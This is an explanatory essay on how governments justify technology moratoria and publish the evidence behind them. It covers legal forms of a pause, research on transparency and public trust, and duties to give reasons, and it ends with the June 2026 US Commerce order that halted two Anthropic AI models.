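# How governments explain a pause on a technology and publish the evidence behind it

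## What a technology pause is and what there is to publish

A technology pause, or moratorium, is a temporary official stop on developing, releasing or using a technology, usually while someone studies its risks or writes rules for it. Governments have paused funding for human cloning, approvals of genetically modified crops, flights of a new airliner, police use of facial recognition and, in June 2026, two AI models. Each time, they had to decide how much to tell the public about what prompted the pause, the evidence for it and what would end it.

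The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where it meant a delay in payment that the emperor granted by edict. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compares twelve historical cases and defines a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. Its designers have to decide its scope (which activities stop), its actors (who adopts it and who must obey it) and its termination conditions, which can be a length of time, a state of the world or a voting rule. Afterwards the activity may resume, with or without limits, or stop for good.

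A moratorium can be a ban in practice. SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, an article about proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, points out that the conditions for lifting one can be so demanding or so vague that nobody could ever meet them. This happened with gene therapy that alters inheritable DNA.

### The forms a pause takes

Governments have several ways to bring a stop about:

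- A legal ban with an end date: California barred facial recognition in police body cameras until the start of 2023.
- A funding pause: President Clinton cut off federal money for human cloning in 1997, and in October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.
- A suspended licence: California's motor vehicle department suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023.
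- A grounding: the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two fatal crashes.
- An export restriction: in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.
- A conditional permission: Washington and Colorado require accountability reporting, testing standards and oversight before public agencies can deploy facial recognition.
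- An undeclared moratorium: the European Union stopped approving genetically modified products for several years around 2000 and denied that it had stopped.

Conditional permission lets the activity go ahead, so it is a borderline case of a pause. This section includes it because governments often choose between it and a complete halt for the same technology. Rutgers Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) describes US cities that banned police facial recognition while some states adopted only safeguards. Daniel Therrien, then Canada's privacy commissioner, gave one reason for narrow measures in testimony (openparliament.ca, 2019). He said that some police uses of facial recognition may serve the public good, so a moratorium is more likely to make sense for particular uses than for the technology as a whole.

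An undeclared pause is the hardest kind to hold anyone to. In June 1999, several EU governments signalled that they would hold up new approvals of biotech products until stricter rules were in place. Herzog and Parson count twelve governments, enough to block a vote, while the American Society of International Law, in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, names only five: Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg. The United States took the matter to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where the EU categorically denied that any moratorium existed. According to the US Trade Representative's office in *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the WTO panel found in 2006 that a moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay in breach of trade rules. The panel called it "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it. Even after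 the ruling, it remained unclear who was responsible. The summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, attributes the blockage to acts and omissions of five member states "and/or" the European Commission.

When governments halt a technology without admitting it, they give no reasons that anyone can contest and set no conditions that anyone can meet. Herzog and Parson think this is partly why the European halt did so little to settle the argument over risk. They also blame opponents' distrust of the EU's expert assessors, and say that much of the opposition was never about health or the environment.

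Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose. Some buy time to assess and control a poorly understood risk, some mark a truce or a partial victory in a moral conflict, and some keep negotiators from taking what they are still bargaining over. The purpose determines what publishing evidence can achieve. Good test results may end a pause that rests on uncertainty about harm, but they will do little to persuade someone who thinks the activity is wrong however safe it becomes.

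### The parts of a decision

Any decision to pause a technology has separate parts, and a government can publish or withhold each one. The table shows these parts for the American cloning pause of 1997, which Herzog and Parson describe in some detail.

| Part | What there is to publish | The 1997 cloning pause |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The power officials relied on, and its limits | The president controlled federal research money; he could only ask private laboratories to hold off |
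| Trigger | The event that prompted the decision | Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep |
| Evidence | The studies, tests and incident records that officials had | Findings on the health risks to a cloned embryo or child |
| Reasons | The argument that leads from facts and law to a stop | Cloning a child was "morally unacceptable", chiefly on grounds of health |
| Release criteria | What must be true before the stop ends | For private laboratories, a "real chance" for the nation to debate the ethics |
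| Procedure and advisers | Who gave advice, in what order and with what interests | The National Bioethics Advisory Commission had ninety days to report |
| Dissent | Objections, and the answers to them | Commissioners struggled to agree on the ethics; the biotechnology industry warned against hasty laws |
| Review date | When officials must look again | The commission proposed a legal moratorium of three to five years |
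| Decision to lift | Who ends the pause, on what findings and with what limits afterwards | Congress never enacted the proposed moratorium, so its fixed term never began to run |

The decision was fairly open in form. The president announced it himself, named the advisers and gave them a deadline. It was weaker in its criterion for lifting the pause, which offers no way to tell when the nation has debated enough, and in its reasons. Most opponents objected to human cloning on moral grounds, but the commissioners could not agree on the moral questions, so they relied on the danger to the cloned child. Herzog and Parson find this mismatch odd. Health risks also tend to shrink as a technique improves, so the published reason could no longer apply while the moral objection that had driven the pause remained.

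The pause on recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different species, is the better example of a clear decision to lift a pause. Researchers themselves suspended some of these experiments in 1974. A year later they met at Asilomar in California, judged the risks manageable and resumed the experiments under strict guidelines.

### Openness about procedure, reasons and data

When a government promises to be transparent about a pause, it could mean at least three things. The political scientists de Fine Licht and Naurin (2010) distinguish two of them in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*. Transparency in process lets people see the actions that shaped the decision, such as meetings, drafts and votes, either live or afterwards. Transparency in rationale gives them the decision with the facts and arguments behind it, while the deliberations stay closed. The Swedish parliament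 works largely in the second way. Parties settle the votes in private negotiations and committees, then use the public debate to explain their positions.

The third kind is openness about the underlying data, meaning the test results, field measurements or incident logs that an outsider could use to check the conclusion. The Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012) requires that people be able to find such data, understand them, judge how reliable the data and their producers are, and use them.

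Each kind can come without the others. The EU's Council of Ministers publishes its votes, but a list of votes doesn't show why anyone voted as they did. A regulator can write a careful statement of reasons about tests that no outsider has seen. Data can also come out with no explanation. *Transparency is Surveillance*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, gives the example of an economist who dumps spreadsheets on a public server, where only another economist can read them. In a technology pause, it is easy to publish reasons without the evidence, because the test data may belong to a company or bear on security. Readers can then follow the argument but have no way to check it.

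Openness about procedure can become hollow if officials move the real discussion out of view. After television cameras came into the Council's meetings, the European commissioner Margot Wallström joked that "we are gaining weight", because ministers had started holding much longer private lunches beforehand. Sweden has had a constitutional right of access to official papers since the eighteenth century, and de Fine Licht and Naurin note that officials there learned to handle delicate business by talking instead of writing. When a Swedish commission investigated the country's secret Cold War cooperation with NATO in 1994, it had to go to London for some of the most important documents. These anecdotes don't show how often this happens, but they are a reason to ask who controls the release. Officials who choose what to disclose can select what makes them look good, which is much harder when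 a reporter or a whistle-blower releases the information first.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Governments often publish in the hope that people will trust them more. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that this is the wrong aim in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from the BBC's Reith Lectures of that year. Trust is people's willingness to rely on an institution, whether or not it is trustworthy enough to deserve it. More trust in an incompetent regulator is harmful, so the sensible aim is for people to trust institutions that deserve it and withhold trust from those that don't. In a later talk, *What we don't understand about trust* (2013), O'Neill said that judging trustworthiness means asking whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Because the judgement is about a particular matter, a person might reasonably trust an aviation regulator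 to spot a faulty sensor and still doubt that it will stand up to the manufacturer.

O'Neill's case against relying on disclosure is roughly that publishing more does little to prevent deception. People need trust exactly where they have no guarantees, so they need some way of judging the other party, and deception defeats that judgement. Secrecy is different from deception, since a doctor who keeps a patient's records private deceives nobody. Officials who know that everything they write will become public may slant it, and a flood of unsorted documents leaves readers no better at telling true from false. Readers are better served by a specific claim that they can trace to a specific source, check, and follow up with questions.

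Hardly anyone has the time to assess a toxicology file or a cyber-attack test. O'Neill's remedy is for institutions to account for their successes and failures to people who have the time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. During a pause, a citizen's trust may therefore rest on knowing that competent outsiders examined the evidence and could speak freely about it.

Part of this argument is weak. O'Neill observes that trust seems to have receded as transparency advanced, and takes this as a sign that openness does not build trust. But elsewhere in the same lectures O'Neill doubts that trust has receded. Polls record what people say, and people who tell pollsters they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations. If the decline is doubtful, it can't count for much against openness. Watching what people do doesn't help with a pause either, because nobody can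 opt out of one, and O'Neill accepts that behaviour is poor evidence where people have no choice. The core claim still holds that disclosure nobody can assess gives nobody a reason to trust. The lectures don't settle the empirical question of whether openness raises or lowers trust in practice.

O'Neill feared that experts under public scrutiny would invent presentable reasons for what they were going to do anyway. Nguyen thinks they may also change what they do, favouring actions that are easy to defend to laypeople. The ratings service Charity Navigator long judged charities mainly by how little they spent on overheads, a measure that looks sensible at a glance. Charities competed on it by cutting staff and administration so far that their work suffered. A regulator who tied the end of a pause to one easily read score would risk the same problem.

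Nguyen doesn't recommend secrecy, though. Experts and officials can be biased or corrupt, and the public often has good reason to suspect them, so the two needs conflict and every case calls for a compromise. For a pause, that compromise should probably favour openness. Nguyen grants that close scrutiny is easiest to justify when the stakes and the risk of corruption are high, and both can easily be high when a government shuts down a company's product or lets a risky one back on the market.

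### Who reads the documents

The company whose product is paused reads what the government publishes most closely, because it needs to know exactly which activities the order covers and what it must show to resume. It may have supplied the data itself, in which case it is mainly interested in how officials interpreted them.

Courts examine whether officials had the power they used and whether their reasons are sound. When there is no written decision, judges must infer one, as the WTO panel in the European case had to do from years of conduct.

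Legislators need precise definitions to decide whether to extend a pause, replace it with a permanent rule or let it lapse. In 1998 a US Senate bill, S. 1601, would have made it a crime to create any human embryo with the technique used to clone Dolly the sheep. Drug companies, medical organisations and research groups campaigned against the bill because they feared it would ban valuable research as well as the cloning of children. A filibuster stopped it.

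Specialists look for methods and raw results in enough detail to find a mistake. Citizens mostly need to know what the pause means for them, who made the decision and how sure they are, and whether anyone independent has checked.

A single text can't easily serve every reader. The detail a specialist needs to find an error will overwhelm everyone else. Nguyen notes that material for the public usually needs translating and simplifying, which removes what a specialist would check. The Royal Society judged that making data usable for non-specialists takes far more effort than sharing them with experts. Confidentiality also divides readers, since a company can see its own trade secrets in full and its competitors can't.

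Even highly intelligent readers can need the plain version of a decision. Nguyen's nuclear scientist is a layperson in medicine and aeronautics, and would need it for a decision about vaccines or aircraft. The Royal Society, whose working group included O'Neill, concluded that most citizens can do little except judge scientific practice and standards, because they cannot judge the evidence itself. A technical file therefore has some public value even if only a few dozen people open it, provided that some of them are independent of the government and publicly report what they find.

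## What openness does to public trust

O'Neill's lectures left open whether openness raises or lowers trust in practice. Researchers have since tested this on tens of thousands of people, mostly by showing them government information and then asking what they think of the government. The effects tend to be small and, on average, slightly positive, but trust fell in some experiments, most clearly when people read that officials had failed at something. Perhaps most usefully for a pause, candour about a product's drawbacks can make people warier of the product and more trusting of the authority that warned them.

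### How researchers measure trust

Some surveys measure trust with a single broad question. The American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, asks how often people can trust the federal government in Washington to do what is right. The answers are hard to interpret because one person might say "only some of the time" because officials seem corrupt, and another because they seem honest but incompetent. Publishing test results might reassure the first person and confirm the fears of the second.

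Many researchers therefore split the judgement into parts. In *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency on Trust*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013) ask people to rate an organisation separately, on five-point scales, for competence (whether it does its job well), benevolence (whether it cares about the citizens it serves) and honesty (whether it tells the truth and keeps its commitments). These parts are close to O'Neill's test of competence, honesty and reliability. Separating them matters for a pause because a single disclosure can raise one rating and lower another, as when a regulator admits to having missed a fault and looks more honest but less competent.

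*Development and validation of the Trust in Government measure (TGM)* uses fairly blunt questions about whether the federal government "has sufficient expertise to lead the country", carries out its duties very well and acts in the best interest of citizens. It also includes an item on whether government decisions support citizens' autonomy, an idea from the developers' qualitative research. Most scales have no such item, so they may miss the resentment of someone who has lost access to a product but still thinks the regulator is competent and honest.

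These scales measure trust rather than trustworthiness, so a fall in trust after an honest disclosure may be the right response. *Between too much and too little*, on the blog DemocracySpot, gives the example of political leaders who played down the seriousness of the pandemic, when distrust was the healthiest option for citizens.

Low trust also differs somewhat from distrust. Someone with no opinion of a regulator and someone who thinks it is covering something up could both give it a middling trust score, but they will react differently to a long report. Latusek, Pikos and Wardaszko (2024), in *Development and validation of a scale for citizen distrust in public organizations*, built a separate measure of distrust because research on public governance had neglected it.

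A trust score also does not measure what people will do. *Compliance with COVID-19 preventive policies and governmental transparency*, an experiment with 722 Taiwanese college students, is one of the few attempts to link trust to behavior. Disclosure was associated with greater compliance with pandemic rules, and trust mediated that association, particularly where trust was low. However, the participants were all students, and nobody observed their behavior outside the study.

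### The average effect

In *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022), Wang and Guan pooled 436 effect sizes from 49 studies. On average, transparency had a positive and statistically significant effect of 0.13 on trust in government. Researchers usually express such effects as a correlation or as a gap between groups in standard deviations, and 0.13 is small on either measure. If it is a correlation, transparency would account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in trust. A gap of 0.13 standard deviations would place the average person who saw the information above about 55 per cent of those who hadn't, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

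Wang and Guan found that openness had a weaker effect on trust when people received the information through a computer or when it concerned how officials reached a decision. Much of what a government publishes during a pause fits both descriptions, since it is typically a web page explaining how officials decided. The effect also varied with the amount of information and with its "colour", meaning how favourable a picture it gives. Neither relationship was linear, so a government can't assume that publishing twice as much will double the gain in trust.

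The true average may be lower still. Ripamonti (2024), in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, reviewed 46 studies and found that 20 had measured openness and trust from the same source, usually by asking the same people how open their government is and how much they trust it. A cheerful person tends to give higher ratings on both questions than a gloomy one, so the answers are correlated even if openness has no effect on trust. Only one of the 20 studies took recommended steps against this. Ripamonti excluded the other 19, of which 90 per cent had reported a positive effect and none a negative one. Any average that includes such surveys is probably too high.

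Of the 27 studies that remained, ten found that transparency raised trust, eight had mixed results, six found that it lowered trust and three found no effect. The split was almost the same for experiments and other study designs. The table breaks the results down by what the government disclosed. Some studies appear in more than one row, and the table omits six that dealt with other kinds of information.

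| What the government disclosed | Raised trust | Mixed | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, such as budgets | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| How officials reached a decision | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The content of a policy | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The results of a policy | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

This count is crude, since it gives a class of students the same weight as a survey of thousands, and "no effect" in a small sample may only mean that the researchers couldn't detect one. Still, it is hard to find in these rows a kind of information that reliably earns trust. Ripamonti's search ended in July 2021, but more recent reviewers don't sound more hopeful. In *Understanding Transparency Failures*, Villeneuve, Heide and Mugellini (2025) set out to catalogue how openness goes wrong, against a background of what they call over-enthusiastic promises.

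*Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders?*, a meta-analysis of 75 studies, found that information about how well public bodies perform had positive effects on people's attitudes. The effects tended to be stronger when a third party sent the information and when the news was good. Governments can make use of the third-party effect by letting an outside body report their test results.

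The other comes from *Regulators as guardians of trust?* (2023), a survey experiment with a representative sample of 5,303 Dutch people. The researchers tested twelve ways of presenting regulators' disclosures about companies, in consumer rights, healthcare safety and nuclear plant safety. Disclosure generally raised trust in the regulated sector slightly, by an amount that depended on the sector and the wording. The results give little support to regulators' occasional fear that publishing what they know about an industry will frighten people away from it. However, the experiment measured trust in the companies, which a regulator that has just stopped their product may not want to raise.

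### Giving reasons and opening the procedure

Swedish political scientists have directly compared giving reasons for a decision with opening up the procedure behind it. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, participants read short fictional stories about representatives making decisions in a school, which varied in how open the process was. The researchers measured whether participants accepted the way the decision was made, which is related to trust but narrower.

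People accepted the procedure more readily when they could see the reasoning, even if they didn't see it live. Representatives who decided behind closed doors and then carefully justified the decision also gained significantly in acceptance. Full openness raised acceptance more than this only if the debate people saw was respectful and rational.

Jenny de Fine Licht, one of the researchers, came to a similar view in *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, a doctoral thesis built on five such experiments. The thesis concludes that justifications alone can work as well as more demanding kinds of openness, or even better. Openness could also backfire, most notably when a decision involved life and death. In one of the Swedish experiments, which Ripamonti summarises, people who learned how officials set priorities in public health care came to trust the health service less. Perhaps they disliked seeing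 anyone weigh one patient against another. But a similar experiment on traffic safety, where lives are also at stake, found no significant effect.

In a 2010 Dutch experiment, also covered in Ripamonti's review, people who received more information about a local council's deliberations through verbatim transcripts trusted the council less. A later Dutch experiment found that openness about regulators' enforcement decisions, which are closer to a pause, raised trust in the agencies. A plausible reason for the difference is that people see an agency doing its job in an enforcement decision but mostly see talk in a transcript.

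For an agency with little time, then, a careful statement of reasons looks like a better use of it than opening the procedure. The Swedish results don't support more than that, because people reading an invented story can't find out whether the stated reasons were the real ones. A sincere justification and a clever rationalisation should therefore gain equal acceptance. This is O'Neill's worry about presentable reasons, and it means that the gain in acceptance is little evidence of whether the decision-makers deserved it. The main reason to open the procedure is to catch bad reasoning, and these experiments didn't try to measure whether openness does that.

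De Fine Licht ran another experiment, with 1,099 participants, in which people who believed that a decision process was open judged it fairer and were more willing to accept the outcome. Their belief depended largely on cues such as statements from outside sources, and much less on how open the process actually was. In *Transparency actually*, De Fine Licht found no direct effect of actual openness on acceptance. A government could therefore gain nothing from publishing everything if prominent critics call it secretive. It could also get credit for candour while publishing very little, if outside sources vouch for it.

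### Unfavourable facts

The 2013 experiments by Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues show most clearly which part of trust declines. The researchers ran three experiments with 381 students in the Netherlands and three with 279 students in South Korea. Some students read web pages about a government policy before filling in a questionnaire, while a control group filled in only the questionnaire. The Dutch pages covered local air pollution, and the Korean pages covered the national government's efforts against identity theft.

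The Korean students' ratings of the government's competence fell in all three experiments:

- by 0.93 points after a complete account of how officials had made the decision
- by 0.4 points after a balanced description of the policy, with its good and bad sides
- by 1.06 points after reading that the policy had produced poor results

The first and last of these are about one point on a five-point scale, or a quarter of the range. Good results brought no matching gain. The Dutch students' ratings hardly changed. Those who read about poor results rated competence lower than those who read about good ones, but neither group differed significantly from the control group.

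Openness did not significantly change how honest or benevolent people in either country thought their government was. This casts some doubt on both the hope that publishing evidence will at least make the government seem more honest and the fear that it will make officials look like liars.

The researchers attribute the gap between the countries to culture. They suggest that Koreans expect more of those in authority and learned from the pages that their government was less all-knowing than they had thought. That may be right, but the design can't establish it, because the topic and the level of government also differed between the countries. Identity theft was a sensitive topic in South Korea, which had recorded more than a million cases in a decade. The control group read nothing, so some of the drop may have come from reminding students of a problem the government hadn't solved. The Korean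 groups were also small.

Two other experiments in Ripamonti's review also suggest that bad news lowers trust. Argentines who read that their local government had missed its targets trusted it less than those who read that it had met them. In a Dutch experiment on environmental results, people trusted the authorities less after a slightly balanced message than after more glowing ones. Neither experiment had a control group, so they show that people trust government more after flattering news than after unflattering news, but not how either compares with saying nothing.

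Openness also affects readers differently. An Irish experiment in 2021 gave people either detailed or sparse information about the government's handling of the pandemic. The detailed version raised trust among people who already trusted the government and lowered it among people who didn't. The average effect would have looked small even though the two groups had moved further apart. Disclosing evidence during a contested pause could easily divide people in the same way.

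The effect of openness also depends on how much people already know. *Transparency and Trust in Government*, an online experiment with 570 people about air pollution, found that openness made no difference to trust among those who already knew the subject well. According to Ripamonti's summary, among people who knew little, a thorough website raised trust in those who generally distrusted government, and a thin one lowered it in those who generally trusted government. A half-hearted disclosure may therefore reduce trust among people who were inclined to believe the agency.

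### A vaccine's drawbacks

A pause usually concerns a product that people might use, so there are two attitudes to watch: what they think of the product and what they think of the authority. The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues measured both during the COVID-19 pandemic. They ran preregistered experiments, meaning that they recorded their plans in advance, with more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans. The participants read different kinds of messages about vaccines. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes the results, which come down to a comparison of three messages:

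| Message | Willingness to be vaccinated | Trust in the health authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Open about neutral or positive facts | Rose | Rose |
| Open about negative facts | Fell | Rose |
| Vague or reassuring, with the drawbacks toned down | Fell | Fell |

The vague message did badly on both counts. Petersen argues that people notice when a message is evasive and suspect that someone is misleading them, which feeds conspiracy theories. An open account of the drawbacks also creates hesitancy, but Petersen calls this hesitancy "reason-based". A doctor can answer a worry about a named side effect by explaining how rare it is, but would find it much harder to answer the suspicion that the authorities are hiding something.

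Other research on vaccines partly supports this. In April 2021, British researchers rewrote messages that urged people to get vaccinated so that they set out benefits, risks and uncertainties instead. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's summary of the trial, readers found the balanced version no less trustworthy, and people with neutral or negative views of the vaccine, whom a health authority most needs to reach, found it slightly more trustworthy.

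When a regulator announces a pause, openness about the risks can build trust, and lower acceptance of the product does little harm because people can't use it anyway. Lower acceptance matters more when the pause ends. The regulator then has to tell people about the remaining risks of a product it now considers fit for use, and some of them will turn it down. With a vaccine in a pandemic, that can lead to deaths. Petersen's results suggest that toning down the risks wouldn't avoid this, since vagueness also lowered acceptance.

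### Whether disclosure feeds suspicion

David Pozen, a legal scholar at Columbia, wrote that "transparency is not, in itself, a coherent normative ideal," a line the Federation of American Scientists quotes with approval. Openness can help or harm depending on the circumstances, and people can use it as a weapon. The federation's examples include President Trump's demand to reveal the legally protected identity of a CIA whistle-blower. Another is a proposal at the US Environmental Protection Agency to disregard research on hazardous materials unless all the underlying data were public, which would have ruled out studies based on confidential medical records. A company that wanted a pause lifted could ask for a similar rule, which would sound like a demand for openness but would disqualify the evidence of harm.

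Pozen's point is chiefly about the purpose of openness, so no trust survey could refute it. Sceptics also make a more testable claim, that disclosure makes people suspicious and exposes the government's disorder. The evidence supports the second part. Trust fell after people read the Dutch council's transcripts, and Korean students thought their government less competent after receiving a full account of its decision-making. There is less evidence that disclosure makes people suspicious, because ratings of honesty didn't fall significantly in either country.

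A government seems to gain little trust merely by being open to inspection. In two survey experiments, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020, *Latent transparency and trust in government*) told Americans about their rights under freedom-of-information law. Knowing about those rights made no difference to trust or lowered it slightly. Some reformers had hoped that citizens would value the right to look at government files even if they disliked what was in them.

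In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, replaced its statement that vaccines have no link with autism. Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* quotes the new text, which stressed that studies had not ruled out a link. European researchers tested the change on more than 2,900 American adults, and those who read the text emphasising uncertainty trusted the agency less, according to the University of Copenhagen (2026). Scientists broadly agree on this question, so the new text exaggerated the doubt. The result is therefore evidence against misleading people about uncertainty and does not change the case for admitting real uncertainty.

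Defenders of openness reply that trust won by concealment is fragile, because it collapses when the truth comes out. In Petersen's experiments, vague reassurance failed to win trust even at the start. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* offers some support from the accounts of 763 vaccine-hesitant people. Almost 35 per cent said that scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those who said this, about 61 per cent felt that key information was missing, and about 91 per cent blamed communication they couldn't understand. But people aren't always right about what changed their minds, and a sample of hesitant people can't show how many others the same messages reassured.

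In the Dutch experiment, by contrast, glowing messages earned more trust than balanced ones, at least for the few minutes the study lasted. None of these experiments tested what happens when people who read the flattering version later learn the truth, so the claim that such trust is fragile is reasonable but has not been directly tested.

These results are also weak evidence about secrecy that a government admits to. Petersen's vague messages glossed over the drawbacks, which in O'Neill's terms is closer to deception than to secrecy. An agency that says it holds test results and explains why it can't publish them is open about what it withholds, so it may not lose as much trust.

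### How far the experiments carry over to a real pause

Everyone in an experiment reads the document, but during a real pause most people will never open it. They will hear about it from a news report, a friend or the company whose product was paused. This should shrink the direct effect of whatever the government publishes. It should also make de Fine Licht's finding about outside cues more important, because many people will have an interest in calling the process open or secretive. The effect sizes above are therefore a poor guide to the effect across a whole country, even where the direction is right.

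The comparison with a control group is also misleading in one respect. People in a control group have read nothing and have no reason to wonder why. When a government has just grounded an airliner or withdrawn an AI model, everybody knows that something has happened, and saying nothing will look like a choice. Petersen's vague message is probably a better stand-in for official silence during a pause than an empty control condition. If so, many of the experiments understate the benefit of openness, because they compare it with silence that people don't notice, which isn't an option for a government during a pause.

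How much people have at stake also matters. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues argue that disclosure is only likely to affect trust when people care about the issue, and they picked their topics accordingly. Still, a student reading about air pollution for a study has less at stake than a passenger booked on the grounded aircraft. Petersen's experiments come closer to a real pause because the participants were facing a decision about vaccination. A study in Ripamonti's review also comes closer. Americans who were mailed statements about their own Social Security pensions learned more about the system and became more confident that it would pay them when they retired. It may have helped that the information was about them and answered a question they already had.

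Hardly any of this research follows people for long. Petersen argues that openness protects trust until the next health crisis, but an experiment that measures trust straight after a message can't show that. Openness may also have effects that take years to appear and that trust scores don't measure. In *Seeing the State*, Bauhr, Grimes and Harring (2010) compared countries and concluded that openness in corrupt countries erodes political trust but stimulates civic engagement, which could lead to better government later. That pattern is uncertain, because Ripamonti reports that a later article by Bauhr and Grimes, covering 53 countries, found the link between openness and lower trust in the less corrupt countries instead. Comparisons between countries also can't easily separate the effect of openness from other differences between them.

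Because the evidence depends so much on circumstances, an agency would do well to test its own text. LISAvienna reports that the researchers who studied the CDC's change of wording recommend testing significant changes to health messages where possible, to see how the public understands them. There is rarely time for this before an emergency pause, but there usually is before announcing that a pause is over. The second announcement is also harder to write, because it has to tell people about the remaining risks of a product they are about to get back.

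## Writing the reasons for a pause

The participants in the Swedish experiments could not tell whether a decision-maker's stated reasons were the real ones, and judges have the same difficulty. Lawmakers and courts have mostly dealt with it by requiring officials to write down their reasons when they decide and then holding them to what they wrote. When the US Commerce Department restricted two AI models in June 2026, it was under almost no such duty, and it published no reasons.

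### Legal duties to give reasons

The US *Administrative Procedure Act* of 1946, which sets the ordinary rules for federal agencies, lets a court overturn a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained this standard in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had withdrawn a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because it expected carmakers to fit belts that drivers could detach. The Court ruled that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found led to its choice. The road safety agency failed this test because it never explained why it didn't just require airbags. Since the case was about removing a safety rule, it means that an agency must give reasons for lifting a restriction as well as for imposing one.

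*SEC v. Chenery* stops officials from defending a decision in court with reasons they didn't rely on when they made it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had barred the managers of a utility company from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganisation. The commission relied on older court rulings, and in 1943 the Supreme Court found that those rulings didn't support the order. The commission's lawyers offered other arguments, but the Court refused to consider them because the commission hadn't used them in making its decision. The commission then reissued the order with reasons drawn from its own experience, which the managers could contest in court, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld it.

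Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. The people affected can use those reasons to decide whether to challenge an act, and the EU courts can use them to review it. A court can annul an act for inadequate reasons alone, even if the decision might have been right.

Trade law contains something close to a template for a pause. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement) normally requires governments to base restrictions on a risk assessment. As an exception, Article 5.7 lets a government act provisionally on the information it has when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but the government must seek the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. To explain such a measure honestly, officials would have to state what they know, what they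 don't know and how they plan to find out. The agreement doesn't cover AI models, but the same questions apply to a pause on them.

### Why Commerce could issue a bare order

The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section for export controls exempts them, with two narrow exceptions, from the usual duty to consult the public on new rules, the requirements for formal hearings, and the whole chapter on court review, which contains the "arbitrary" or "capricious" test. The Freedom of Information Act still applies, so anyone can request the records, although officials can withhold classified ones.

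US courts have left companies only a narrow way to challenge export restrictions. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (D.C. Circuit, 2022), a Chinese company challenged the US Commerce Department's decision to bar it from receiving US exports because of forced labour, which it denied using. The judges quoted an earlier ruling that called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". They held that the company must show that officials plainly broke a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute, and that an ordinary legal error or a dispute about the facts isn't enough.

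Commerce's own regulations require "specific and articulable facts" before it adds a company to that blacklist, and the company argued that Commerce had given none. The judges doubted that a court could enforce an agency's own regulation in this way, and added that the claim would fail even if it could. Officials can thus have a duty to rely on facts even though hardly anyone can enforce that duty. Moloney (2025), a law student writing about the same blacklist, urged Commerce to give listed companies a factual justification and to cite the part of the statute that covers the security concern.

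Commerce used an "is informed" letter against Anthropic, which is even less public than a blacklist. Such a letter notifies one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation, and that Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional committee in July that these letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

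A few officials could therefore stop a product without consulting the public or publishing anything, and with little risk that a court would examine their evidence. But under the exemption, Commerce could still have released a statement of reasons with the secret parts removed.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went to the general public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from those abilities, so a government could reasonably worry about a way around them.

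At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

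Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The government didn't publish the letter, but reporters obtained it. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported on 15 June that Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Bloomberg reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which appears in News Times, that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

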